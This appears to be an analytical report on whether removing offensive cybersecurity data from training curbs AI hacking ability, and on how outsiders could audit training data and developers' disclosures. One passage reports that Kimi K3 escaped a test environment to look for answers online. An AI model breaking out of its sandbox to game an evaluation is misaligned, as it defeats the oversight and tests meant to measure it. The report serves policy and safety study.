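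Several things could explain why most of the gain survived. General practice with code and tools may have taught the model ways of working that also suit exploitation, as it did when Luo and colleagues trained a model on ordinary terminal tasks. The model may have become better at using security knowledge that K3 already had but could rarely apply. Or Moonshot's filter may have missed many security tasks, especially ones that looked like debugging. In that case, a better filter would have had a larger effect, and the result would be weaker evidence about general skill.

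The model's coding scores don't obviously support the first explanation. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3, a small rise beside the jump from 33.3% to 81.0% on exploits. But every step of an exploit has to work. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 98%, its chance of completing a ten-step exploit rises from 35% to 82%. A model that has become more reliable at ordinary steps could therefore improve greatly at exploitation.

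Some outside evidence suggests that K3.1 Pro did become more reliable. Agent Arena ranks models by how they perform on long tasks from real users, including whether the commands they run produce errors. IT之家 reports that K3 was 4.5% worse than the average model at running commands and that K3.1 Pro was 7.9% better. The overall ranking, based on more than 17,500 sessions, puts K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th among all models.

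Agent Arena doesn't measure hacking, however. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so other groups can now test K3.1 Pro's exploit skill, but no independent results appear to be public yet. There also appears to be no technical report describing the removal in detail. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison between the two versions because Moonshot released only one of them.

### Which frontier the model stays behind

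Moonshot justifies the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow over AI-powered cyberattacks* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

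Maier objects that the comparison with closed models uses an internal test that nobody can check. But IT之家's list includes no xdev-bench-hard scores for closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It does include scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests that outside researchers built.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 74.7 | 20.7 |
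| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 100 | 42.4 |

K3.1 Pro trails all three closed models on both tests. Maier notes that Moonshot took its competitors' scores from a mix of leaderboards, other companies' publications and its own runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The models rank in the same order on both tests, however.

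These scores don't establish the three-month claim, though, because all three closed models came out in September. Older results are mixed. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that leading American models averaged 76.2% in the British and American government assessment of Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro's 74.7 is just below that average, which is consistent with Moonshot's claim. But in Anthropic's own runs of ExploitBench, Mythos 5 collected an average of 10.80 of the 16 flags, or about 68%. If Moonshot's score is also a share of flags, K3.1 Pro did better than Mythos 5. Different testers use different software and time limits, so neither comparison can confirm or refute the claim.

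Closed models are also the wrong standard if the worry is misuse, because the relevant comparison is the best model a criminal can use freely, and most of those are open-weight. Anthropic's safeguards make it harder for an ordinary customer to get an exploit from its models, but someone who downloads K3.1 Pro faces no such barrier.

By that standard, it is unclear whether Moonshot kept to its principle. On xdev-bench-hard, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which Constantin describes as an open model, solved one more task than the released K3.1 Pro. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have solved one more than V4.1-Flash. But K3.1 Pro beat GLM-5.3 by 20 points on ExploitBench and by almost six on ExploitGym, and IT之家 gives no DeepSeek score for either test. Even after the removal, K3.1 Pro may well be the strongest open-weight model for writing exploits.

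### Hy4 and the attempt to keep defensive material

Tencent reportedly filtered Hy4's training data more selectively, keeping material on finding and fixing flaws but leaving out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. A penetration test is an attack that an organisation arranges on its own systems to find weaknesses.

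The evidence that removing offensive data worked is weak. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced Hy4's cyber functions before release, and they describe recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as weaker at offence and better at defence. They give no test scores for either claim. To support the claims about offence and defence, Tencent would need to compare Hy4 with a version trained on the excluded material, testing both models on exploitation and repair.

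The results for Opus 5 and *Feyospace-v1* give Hy4's design some support. They suggest that exploiting flaws depends more on specialized practice than finding them does. If so, Tencent's choice of which data to remove was sensible.

Moonshot's result is less encouraging. K3.1 Pro still solved 81.0% of the tasks in a test of exploitation, the skill Tencent wanted to reduce, after Moonshot had removed security material from two stages. Tencent also kept material on how to find flaws, which is part of what an exploit requires. Hy4 may be weaker than K3.1 Pro in general and could score much lower for that reason, so a low score alone would not show that Tencent's exclusions were responsible.

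### Beam, a model trained from scratch

Reflection was better placed than Moonshot to test the effect of excluding offensive data because it trained Beam from scratch. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection reportedly excluded exploit collections and malware source code. If it did so from the first stage of training, Beam lacks at least some of the material that K3.1 Pro probably inherited from K3.

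Beam's other training included a lot of practice that seems to carry over to security. Its mid-training data covered software engineering, competitive programming and terminal use. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The team reports that Beam's abilities kept improving as the team added computing power, with no sign of levelling off. Exploit collections and malware source code are a narrow category, and leaving them out would not prevent Beam from learning to read unfamiliar code or recover from a failed attempt.

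The safety result in Reflection's summary is that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over several kinds of harm. A model can refuse to write an exploit that it is able to write, so the refusal rate is little evidence of whether the exclusions worked. People who download an open-weight model can also train it to stop refusing, which makes refusal a weaker protection than a lack of knowledge would be.

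Reflection also evaluated Beam's offensive cyber skill, and Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench, tested the model separately. Outside testing can establish how dangerous a finished model is, which may be all a developer needs to know before a release, but it can't show how much the data affected the result. A low score could come from the exclusions, from Beam's size or from a weakness in long tasks. Reflection could distinguish these causes only by training a second Beam with the excluded material. If the exclusions began in pretraining, Reflection would have to repeat that stage, whereas Moonshot had to repeat only the later ones.

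Starting with smaller versions of Beam would cost less. But if those models can't exploit anything, the experiments can't measure what exploit data adds. Roland and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments with cybersecurity papers.

### Dividing data into offence and defence

Tencent's and Reflection's rules both assume that a developer can tell offensive data from defensive data, which is hard to do with a patch. Suppose a picture viewer copies an image's title into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, and a patch adds the check. Programmers can learn from the patch how to prevent the mistake, but attackers can also learn that machines without the update still have it, and which part of the image to look at. Both learn from the same few lines, so no filter can remove what helps attackers and keep what helps programmers.

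Almost every developer would keep the patch. Removing patches would badly damage a coding model, since a large share of them fix ordinary bugs and often look just like the ones that fix vulnerabilities. Tencent's rule presumably keeps patches too, because they concern fixing flaws.

Exercises built from a patch are easier to sort than documents, whose vocabulary often doesn't make their aim clear. CyberFactory's crash tasks and CVE-Factory's repair tasks start from similar public records, but the check that defines success makes the aim of each exercise fairly clear. A developer could therefore drop any of its reinforcement-learning tasks that reward control of the target.

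Even then, some offensive skill would remain. Triggering a flaw before repairing it makes the repair easier to check, so a model that practises repair may learn to write a PoC without ever being rewarded for one. The steps from a PoC to an exploit are more specific to offence, since repairing a program rarely requires taking control of it.

Most of a penetration-test report describes an attack step by step, with evidence that each step worked. But the testers write it for the people who secure the network, and each finding normally comes with an assessment of its severity and advice on how to fix it. A filter that classifies whole documents would probably label the report offensive and remove the advice along with the attack.

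Token filtering of the kind that Rathi and Radford tested might keep the advice and hide the steps. That would preserve some of the value, but much of it lies in the connection between the two. The advice to stop reusing an administrator's password is common. A model learns more about why it matters, and how urgent it is, from an account of testers who used one stolen password to move from a receptionist's computer to the payroll server. The same account could also help a model plan such an attack.

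Tencent's exclusion of penetration testing therefore has a drawback, but it may also have a benefit. Penetration-test reports describe many of the common weaknesses, such as reused passwords, that also appear in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. A model trained on fewer of these reports might be worse at breaking into a poorly secured company, although the effect could be small because general knowledge of these weaknesses is so widespread.

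The case for excluding reverse engineering seems weaker. Attackers use it to look for flaws in commercial programs whose source code they don't have. But analysts also use it to work out what a suspicious file from a hospital or a bank does, because they don't have its source code either. A rule that keeps "finding and fixing flaws" but drops reverse engineering therefore excludes a large part of everyday defensive work.

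Reflection's categories are easier to justify. Malware source code and exploit collections consist largely of finished attack tools that few programmers need. Some defenders do need them, for example to recognise a new variant of old malware or to check that a patch stops a known exploit. Still, a developer loses less by excluding them than by excluding all discussion of penetration testing, though the narrower exclusion probably also does less to limit the model's offensive capabilities.

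Anthropic makes a similar distinction through safeguards on the use of Opus 5, which it can relax for security professionals who apply. Tencent made its distinction in the training data, so it affects criminals and the analysts at the hospital equally.

### Moonshot's case for open weights

Moonshot argues that open weights help defenders because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Maier adds that the company wants capability to spread gradually, which would presumably give defenders time to adapt.

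Open-weight models have considerable advantages. A company that runs an old billing system may have nobody left who understands the code, and may be unwilling or legally unable to send it to a foreign AI provider. The company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and it won't lose access if a provider changes its prices or decides that security questions are too risky to answer.

K3.1 Pro's size weakens the argument somewhat. IT之家 calculates that its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes in their usual form and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Both are far too large for an ordinary computer, so the small organisations with neglected software are the least likely to run the model themselves. Most would have to use Moonshot's service or rent the model from a hosting company. They would still benefit from competition between hosts, but they would lose much of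 the privacy advantage.

The same obstacle stops amateur attackers from running the model at home, but it does less to stop a criminal group that can rent servers and nothing to stop a government. The licence is not much of an obstacle either. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that anyone may use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with special conditions only for large businesses. Companies that sell access and earn more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name.

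Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who found in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's open-weight model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot can't see what people do with copies of K3.1 Pro's weights, and it can't recall them if hackers use them in a similar way.

Removing data is one of the few precautions that still work after someone downloads a model's weights, but it reduces the benefit that Moonshot claims for open weights. Checking whether an old program is safe takes a model with knowledge of how such programs fail. A team with hundreds of reported flaws needs to find out which ones an attacker could really exploit, and writing an exploit is often the most convincing way to do that. Moonshot removed "cyber-related" data, a broader category than Tencent's. The published comparison covers only exploitation, so nobody outside the company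 knows how much worse the removal made the model at auditing or repair.

Removing offensive data may also harm mainly defenders. An attacker with enough money can retrain an open-weight model on public exploits and write-ups, and could recover nearly all of the lost capability. The experiments in biology suggest that filtering only makes this retraining more expensive. Ordinary defenders, such as the owner of an old billing system, will use the model as released and could be left with a weaker tool.

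This argument applies most strongly to professional attackers. Many other people will use the model as released, and retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes far more hardware and skill than retraining the small models in the biology experiments. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material offers a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". Both are still largely unknown from Moonshot's own figures. The released model has high coding scores, but without matching scores for the other version, we can't tell how the removal affected coding ability.

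### China's draft export rules

Chinese developers also have a legal reason to reduce cyber capability. In mid-October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on AI that people could use for attacks. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malware, and would restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Ding and Anderson add that language models deemed "world-leading" could face restrictions on deployment abroad. The draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

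Such rules pose a greater risk to open-weight developers than to most companies. Publishing weights on Hugging Face, an American site, immediately makes the model available abroad, and the developer can't withdraw it if officials object. A company that has removed offensive data can cite the removal if the ministry asks what it has exported.

The timing suggests that the draft was not Moonshot's only reason. The company announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft, which is hardly enough time to train two versions of a model this large. Moonshot may have known about the draft in advance, or it may have responded to earlier pressure. Constantin reports that K3 had drawn criticism in August after it escaped from a test environment to look for answers online. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also gave a safety reason in November, saying that models would soon be able to do real harm.

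Other companies took different approaches. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, which prevents the export of the full model but also gives up the benefits of openness. Z.AI had published GLM-5.3 in August, before the draft, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. These warnings help the organisations that receive them but don't make the model less capable. Removing data falls between the two approaches, because a company can publish a model and still claim to have reduced the danger.

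The ministry's draft proposes to restrict tools that discover vulnerabilities, whereas Tencent reportedly kept material on finding flaws when it removed offensive data. If officials applied this restriction broadly, it could cover a good defensive model as easily as an offensive one. A company that wanted to be sure of complying would then remove defensive material too, and users abroad would lose help with securing their software.

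Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, which tracks hacking in Asia and the Pacific, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. If he is right, the rules are partly meant to keep them in China. A developer could satisfy the ministry by training a full version for Chinese customers and a reduced one for export, but someone could still use the full version to attack foreign networks.

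The rules also give developers a reason to present their results selectively. A company that hopes to export its model has to persuade officials that the removal worked and that the model is not world-leading in hacking, while persuading customers that the model lost nothing they need. An unpublished test with perhaps 21 tasks makes it easy to choose results that support both claims.

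## Auditing the training data itself

Moonshot and Anthropic say they kept cyber material out of some of their training, and Tencent reportedly did the same. None of them has published the data, so outsiders can't check these claims. An auditor with access to both the data and the filter could learn much more. Olmo, the model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good case to study because anyone can download its training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry confirms that Ai2 released the base model's data and documented its use.

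Ai2 publishes this data in two versions, and an auditor has to pick the right one. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the pool for Olmo 3's pretraining holds the 9.31 trillion tokens that survived cleaning, while the mix holds the 5.93 trillion that the team selected for training. At least two-thirds of the pool's web documents are missing from the mix, so an exploit write-up in the pool may never have reached a model. The team repeated code about three times, however, which increased it from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix. Even the published mix is a reconstruction of what the training runs sampled, and training of the 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, before covering the whole mix.

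### Searching the corpus

The simplest audit searches the corpus for known security material, such as CVE numbers, names of attack tools and distinctive sentences from competition write-ups. Searching an internet-sized corpus first requires an index. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes one that finds exact strings, and uses it to monitor whether benchmark questions have leaked into web data. The same kind of search on the released data of RedSage and CyberFactory could show whether that data contains material from the tests on which the projects report gains.

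Other indexes allow looser matching. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld et al., 2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a fully open Swiss model. Its search ignores capitalization and accents, and can allow a set number of extra words inside a phrase. The work took 7,741 node-hours on a supercomputer, less than 0.1% of the computing used to train Apertus. A developer could easily supply that much computing, though a small outside group might not be able to.

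A search can return many irrelevant documents. The team looked for 17 chemical names from a book on chemical weapons and found at least one of them in 2.96 million English documents. Glycerine, nitric acid and hydrogen cyanide were among the most common, and most pages that mention them have nothing to do with weapons. Tool names would cause the same problem in a security audit, since Hydra is a password-guessing program but also a constellation and a mythical monster. A CVE number is much less ambiguous, but someone still has to read the page to find out whether it is an advisory, a patch note or a working exploit.

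A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the material is absent. A write-up can describe a flaw without giving its CVE number, and a trajectory can show a model crashing a program without using any security vocabulary. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found many of the rare, clearly weapons-related names in non-English text, so an auditor who searches only in English will miss some material. The data may also predate what the auditor is looking for. Olmo 3's web pages come from crawls up to the end of 2024, so they can't include an advisory published in 2025.

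### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

An auditor can also start from a model's output and search the training data for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Olmo 2 across 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training. According to Business Wire, Ai2 planned to enable the tool for Olmo 3 shortly after that model's release.

The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. Scanning trillions of tokens for each stretch would take far too long, so the tool uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then much like looking up a word in a dictionary and takes about 40 steps.

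Most of these matches are uninteresting, so the tool scores each one by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Matches that are long or contain rare words get low scores. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation.

Tracing an answer of that length takes about 4.5 seconds on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. In an evaluation by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

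A match shows that the model could have learned a phrase from a document, but the team warns against treating that document as the cause of the output. Suppose a model describes a flaw that "allows remote attackers to execute arbitrary code", a stock phrase in vulnerability records. OLMoTrace may still treat the phrase as distinctive, because it multiplies the frequencies of single words and ignores how often those words occur together. The tool would then show ten records chosen at random from all those that contain the phrase. The model might have written the same sentence if any one of them, or all ten, had been missing from its training data.

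The tool can also miss the real source, especially in code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on seven-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share. A model that adapts a published exploit to a new target would probably rename variables and functions too.

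### Estimating which documents mattered

What an auditor really wants to know is how the answer would have changed if the model had trained without a certain document. Retraining the model once for each document is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. For a document *d* and an answer *a*, the estimate is:

influence(*d*, *a*) = *g*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*d*)

Here *g* is a gradient, a list of how the model's error on a text would change with a small change to each parameter. *H* describes how sharply the gradients change across the training data. A document scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would reduce the error, which is rarely true of language models. *H* is also far too large to compute in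 full, so every practical method approximates it.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of these approximations against real retraining. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the text that supported certain facts. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for instance, they removed every sentence that named both places. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that name was very common. Comparing the models identified facts that a model knew only if it was trained on the supporting text. The researchers checked whether the influence scores also identified that text.

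Even with the best method, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences named both halves of the fact, and only 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. For one grammatical pattern, the share was much higher, at up to 86%. With another method, about two-thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model named only one half of the fact. These sentences may still have helped the model, for example by making "Paris" a likely word. In a security audit, the top documents behind a correct answer about a flaw might likewise discuss the affected product without mentioning the flaw.

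Retraining without the supporting text lowered accuracy on 601 facts only from 18.8% to 15.1%. But the filtered model missed 52 of the roughly 113 facts that the full model got right, and it got about 30 others right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one fact also removes a tempting wrong answer to questions about others. Chance may explain some of the changes, because they trained each model only once and gave the two models their data in different orders. A net score can therefore hide much of a filter's effect, so an auditor should look at individual questions.

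The project used 1,730 GPU-hours, although the models were small and the team scored only a sample of about five million sentences. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about a thousand times as much text as the largest corpus in the experiment. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes working backwards from a model's answer. The method briefly trains the model towards and away from that answer, then measures which training documents the model has become better or worse at predicting. This still requires running the model over every candidate document.

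Attribution is more practical for fine-tuning data, which is much smaller. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies it to security with CodeTracer, a method for finding the training examples behind unsafe generated code. CodeTracer writes a summary of the unsafe behaviour, retrieves the most similar functions from the fine-tuning set, and uses a language model to check whether each one behaves the same way. This check ignores renamed variables, so CodeTracer avoids OLMoTrace's main difficulty with code. However, it still finds similar examples without measuring their effect, and it misses any harmful example that the first search doesn't retrieve.

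Researchers have also used Olmo's data to trace broader abilities. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that writing rich in dialogue had an unusually large influence on the model's social reasoning. Ai2 also reports that the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual post-training examples and tested targeted fixes. A similar study could test whether a model's skill at finding flaws comes mainly from security write-ups or from examples of ordinary debugging.

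*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the attribution method that supports the claim they want to make. For example, a developer who wanted to show that exploit data had no effect could try several methods and publish the most convenient result. Auditors can guard against this by naming their methods in advance. They should also include keyword search, which in some earlier studies found the text that supports a fact better than attribution did. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is worth using only where it works better than alternatives that use the same resources.

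### Training with and without a slice of data

Training two models that differ only in one slice of data gives the most direct evidence of what that slice does. Ai2 makes this easier by publishing a 157-billion-token sample of its pretraining mix, including 121 billion tokens from the web. If security text is as common there as Suryanto and colleagues found in FineWeb, the sample has about 0.7 billion tokens of it. An auditor could replace those tokens with the same amount of other text and train one model on each version. The amounts have to match so that the second model doesn't also get less training.

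Ai2 itself used very small proxy models to choose its mix. Each had 30 million parameters and trained on three billion tokens, which takes roughly one two-millionth of the computing needed to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model. Models this small score no better than chance on many code and mathematics tests. The team therefore measured how much probability they gave to the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ *P*(answer) / length of the answer in bytes

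A model's prediction error on a correct answer can fall long before the model can write that answer itself. An auditor could use this measure to check whether training on security text makes a model better at predicting a correct patch. It works less well for exploits, because a model may learn to predict a finished write-up without getting better at the work it describes.

The evidence is mixed on whether small models can predict how training data affects large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that training data influences small and large models in broadly consistent ways. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models can rank datasets wrongly when every run uses the same standard settings, and that a very small learning rate (the size of each update) makes the rankings more reliable. An auditor should therefore check that a result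 holds under different settings.

Small models are most useful for studying behaviour they already show. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained a model on code with no detectable vulnerabilities. The model's code had fewer security problems and was correct about as often. Even a weak model can write insecure code, so the comparison could detect a difference. Exploitation is harder to study this way, because small models like Roland and colleagues' would probably fail at it with or without the exploit data. A large model might still learn from write-ups that a small one couldn't follow.

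### Sampling what a filter let through

An auditor who wants to know what a filter missed can read a random sample of the documents that passed. Suppose that 100 million documents passed and that reviewers find nothing offensive in a random 3,000. The 95% upper bound on the share of offensive documents is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

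In a corpus of 100 million documents, a bound of 0.1% is 100,000 documents. If the filter had removed 400,000 offensive documents, its recall could be as low as 80%, even though reviewers found none in the sample. To bring the bound down to 1,000 documents, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 without finding an offensive one, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. This also assumes that they recognise every offensive document they read. If they catch only 80%, the original bound rises to about 125,000.

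Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, ran into this problem when they looked for extremist text in Dolma, an earlier Olmo corpus. They used language models to classify 200,000 random documents but found no convincing way to check the documents the models had not flagged, so they presented their result as a lower bound.

Using models as reviewers saves time but adds false alarms. One model flagged 390 of the documents as extremist under at least one of three definitions, and a second model also flagged 217 of those. An expert in extremism read 30 texts that both models had flagged and classed only ten as extremist and another six as hate speech. Auditors must correct such a count for false alarms before using it as a lower bound.

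Auditors can find misses faster if the filter gives each document a score. Most of the documents it wrongly let through will probably have scored just below the removal threshold, so reviewers can read more documents from that range. In the following invented example, they read 1,500 documents from a narrow band below the threshold and 1,500 from the rest.

| Documents that passed | Number | Read | Offensive | Estimated total |
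|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 1,500 | 30 | 20,000 |
| All others | 99 million | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers found 30 offensive documents among the 3,000 they read, or 1%. Applying that rate to the whole corpus would give a million, which is 50 times too high because the reviewers oversampled the band of suspicious documents. Each document they read in the band represents about 667 in the corpus, while each one outside it represents 66,000. All 30 offensive documents were in the band, so the weighted estimate is 20,000, or 0.02% of the corpus. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain no offensive documents more than half the time.

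Sampling the band finds more documents but loosens the upper bound for the rest. With only 1,500 documents sampled outside the band, all of them clean, the upper bound there is about 200,000, twice the bound from the simple random sample. The filter may also make its worst mistakes far from the threshold. For example, a classifier trained on English advisories might give a very low score to a Russian exploit guide. Auditors therefore need both kinds of sample, and they can add a third from documents that contain CVE numbers or tool names.

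Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as offensive. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) divides security text into practical material on hands-on attacks and everything else, and notes that harmless security knowledge is close to the dangerous kind. Its keywords for practical text include "fuzz", but fuzzing is also used defensively, as in Google's OSS-Fuzz, which helps developers find flaws in their own software. If two reviewers label the same few hundred documents separately, the auditor can see how much the result depends on the definition.

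### The records an audit needs

None of these methods works well unless the developer keeps records as it goes.

| Stage | What to keep | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sources, dates and document counts | Whether exploit archives went in |
| Filtering | Rules, classifier version, threshold and every document's score | Where to look for misses |
| Removal | The removed documents, or their addresses and fingerprints | How much harmless text the filter deleted |
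| Mixing | How often each document appeared, and at which stage | What the model really trained on |
| Synthetic data | Teacher model, prompts, source documents and checks | Whether security skill came from a teacher |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, success checks and results | Whether any task rewarded an attack |

*VectraYX-Nano* (2026), which describes a small Spanish security model, lists the model's training corpus source by source. The list includes 87,998 vulnerability records and 2,385 translated entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, so readers can easily see that the model trained on offensive material.

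Removed documents matter because routine filters can accidentally delete vulnerability records, as Kassianik and colleagues found. Olmo 3's first filters discarded 84.6% of 252.6 billion web documents, partly for having too many symbols or too few letters, and these rules could also delete vulnerability records. Ai2 has published its processing code and the original crawls are public, so an auditor could rerun the filters and check. If the sources are private, the developer has to keep the removed documents so that an auditor can examine them. It could show dangerous ones to the auditor under supervision without publishing them.

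Even Olmo's unusually full record has a gap where the training data is synthetic. *Open and Shut* notes that Ai2 used Qwen to generate some of the mathematics data and took reasoning examples from GPT-4. Neither model's training data is public, so readers can inspect what these teacher models wrote for Olmo but not what they were trained on. For security trajectories, disclosing the teacher's name and prompts would at least show whether a model with strong hacking skills had produced them.

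An audit needs a separate entry for reinforcement-learning tasks because a text search may not reveal whether a task's check rewards repairing a system or taking it over. Moonshot traced K3.1 Pro's skill with exploits to two sources, and an audit that covered only documents would have missed one of them.

A developer could also leave something out of the record. Auditors can partly test for this using intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An auditor can load one, continue training on the data listed in the record, and see whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. Small numerical differences would prevent an exact match, and the test might miss a few omitted documents. But the auditor can check a short stretch of training without repeating the whole run. Ai2 publishes such checkpoints for Olmo 3, and CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases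 fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the K2-Horizon release includes them for models of up to 375 billion parameters.

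## Auditing a finished model without access to its data

Few developers publish their training data as Ai2 does. Outsiders have to rely on legally required disclosures and tests of the finished model to find out what other developers included in their training data or kept out of it.

### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including an open-weight model, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format of the summary. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing it a year later and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

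The summary covers every stage of training, but only in outline. Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the largest of which is over 10 trillion tokens, and don't have to give the mix of sources. They must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that they used. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 450 billion tokens. Suryanto and colleagues found 89.8 billion tokens of security pages in FineWeb, so a developer could add a public security corpus of that size without naming it.

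A developer could also fill in the template without mentioning a filter that removed security material. The template's heading for removed content concerns content that is illegal in the EU, and most writing about exploits is legal. The instructions for that heading exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part, but a phrase such as "filtered for quality and safety" might be enough.

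Exploit-writing tasks fit the form even less well because it has no heading for reinforcement-learning environments. A developer could mention these tasks under source code or "other sources" and call them programming exercises.

The template is stricter about distillation. Developers must name any general-purpose model on the market whose outputs they used to create training data, and give some information about any other models they used for this.

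The Commission chose this level of detail to help copyright holders and people whose personal data is in the training set, while keeping developers' exact curation methods confidential. Regulators can see more, because Annex XI of the Act includes curation methods, such as filtering, in the technical documentation that developers must give the AI Office on request. An official could therefore ask a developer how it defined a "cyber task", but the developer would not have to publish the answer.

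### What California requires

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, comes closer to requiring disclosure of a filter. Since January 2026, developers have had to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data and why. The California Legislature's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines training to include fine-tuning and testing.

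On a natural reading of California's training data disclosure statute, a developer that deletes exploit write-ups to make a model worse at hacking should disclose that change and its purpose. But a "high-level" summary can be vague, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data only in broad terms.

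The law requires less disclosure about practice tasks. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to explain its purpose. The law also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. A model built only for defensive security might therefore need no documentation, even though its training data would be especially interesting here.

### Three published summaries

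Published summaries vary a lot in what they reveal about security data. The table compares Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), which covers a model specialised in security.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
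| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Latest data | July 2026 | August 2026 | May 2026 |
| Sources of synthetic data | Types of model, no names | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | GPT-4o, GPT-5 and unnamed internal models |
| Security tasks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Scanning, PoCs and patching |
| Removal of security data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

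Anthropic announced at Opus 5's launch that it had avoided training the model on cyber tasks, but the summary doesn't mention this. The company wrote "Not applicable" in the optional field for other information about data processing. It also disclosed that some synthetic data came from its own models that were not on the market. Readers can't tell whether any of those models were better at hacking than Opus 5.

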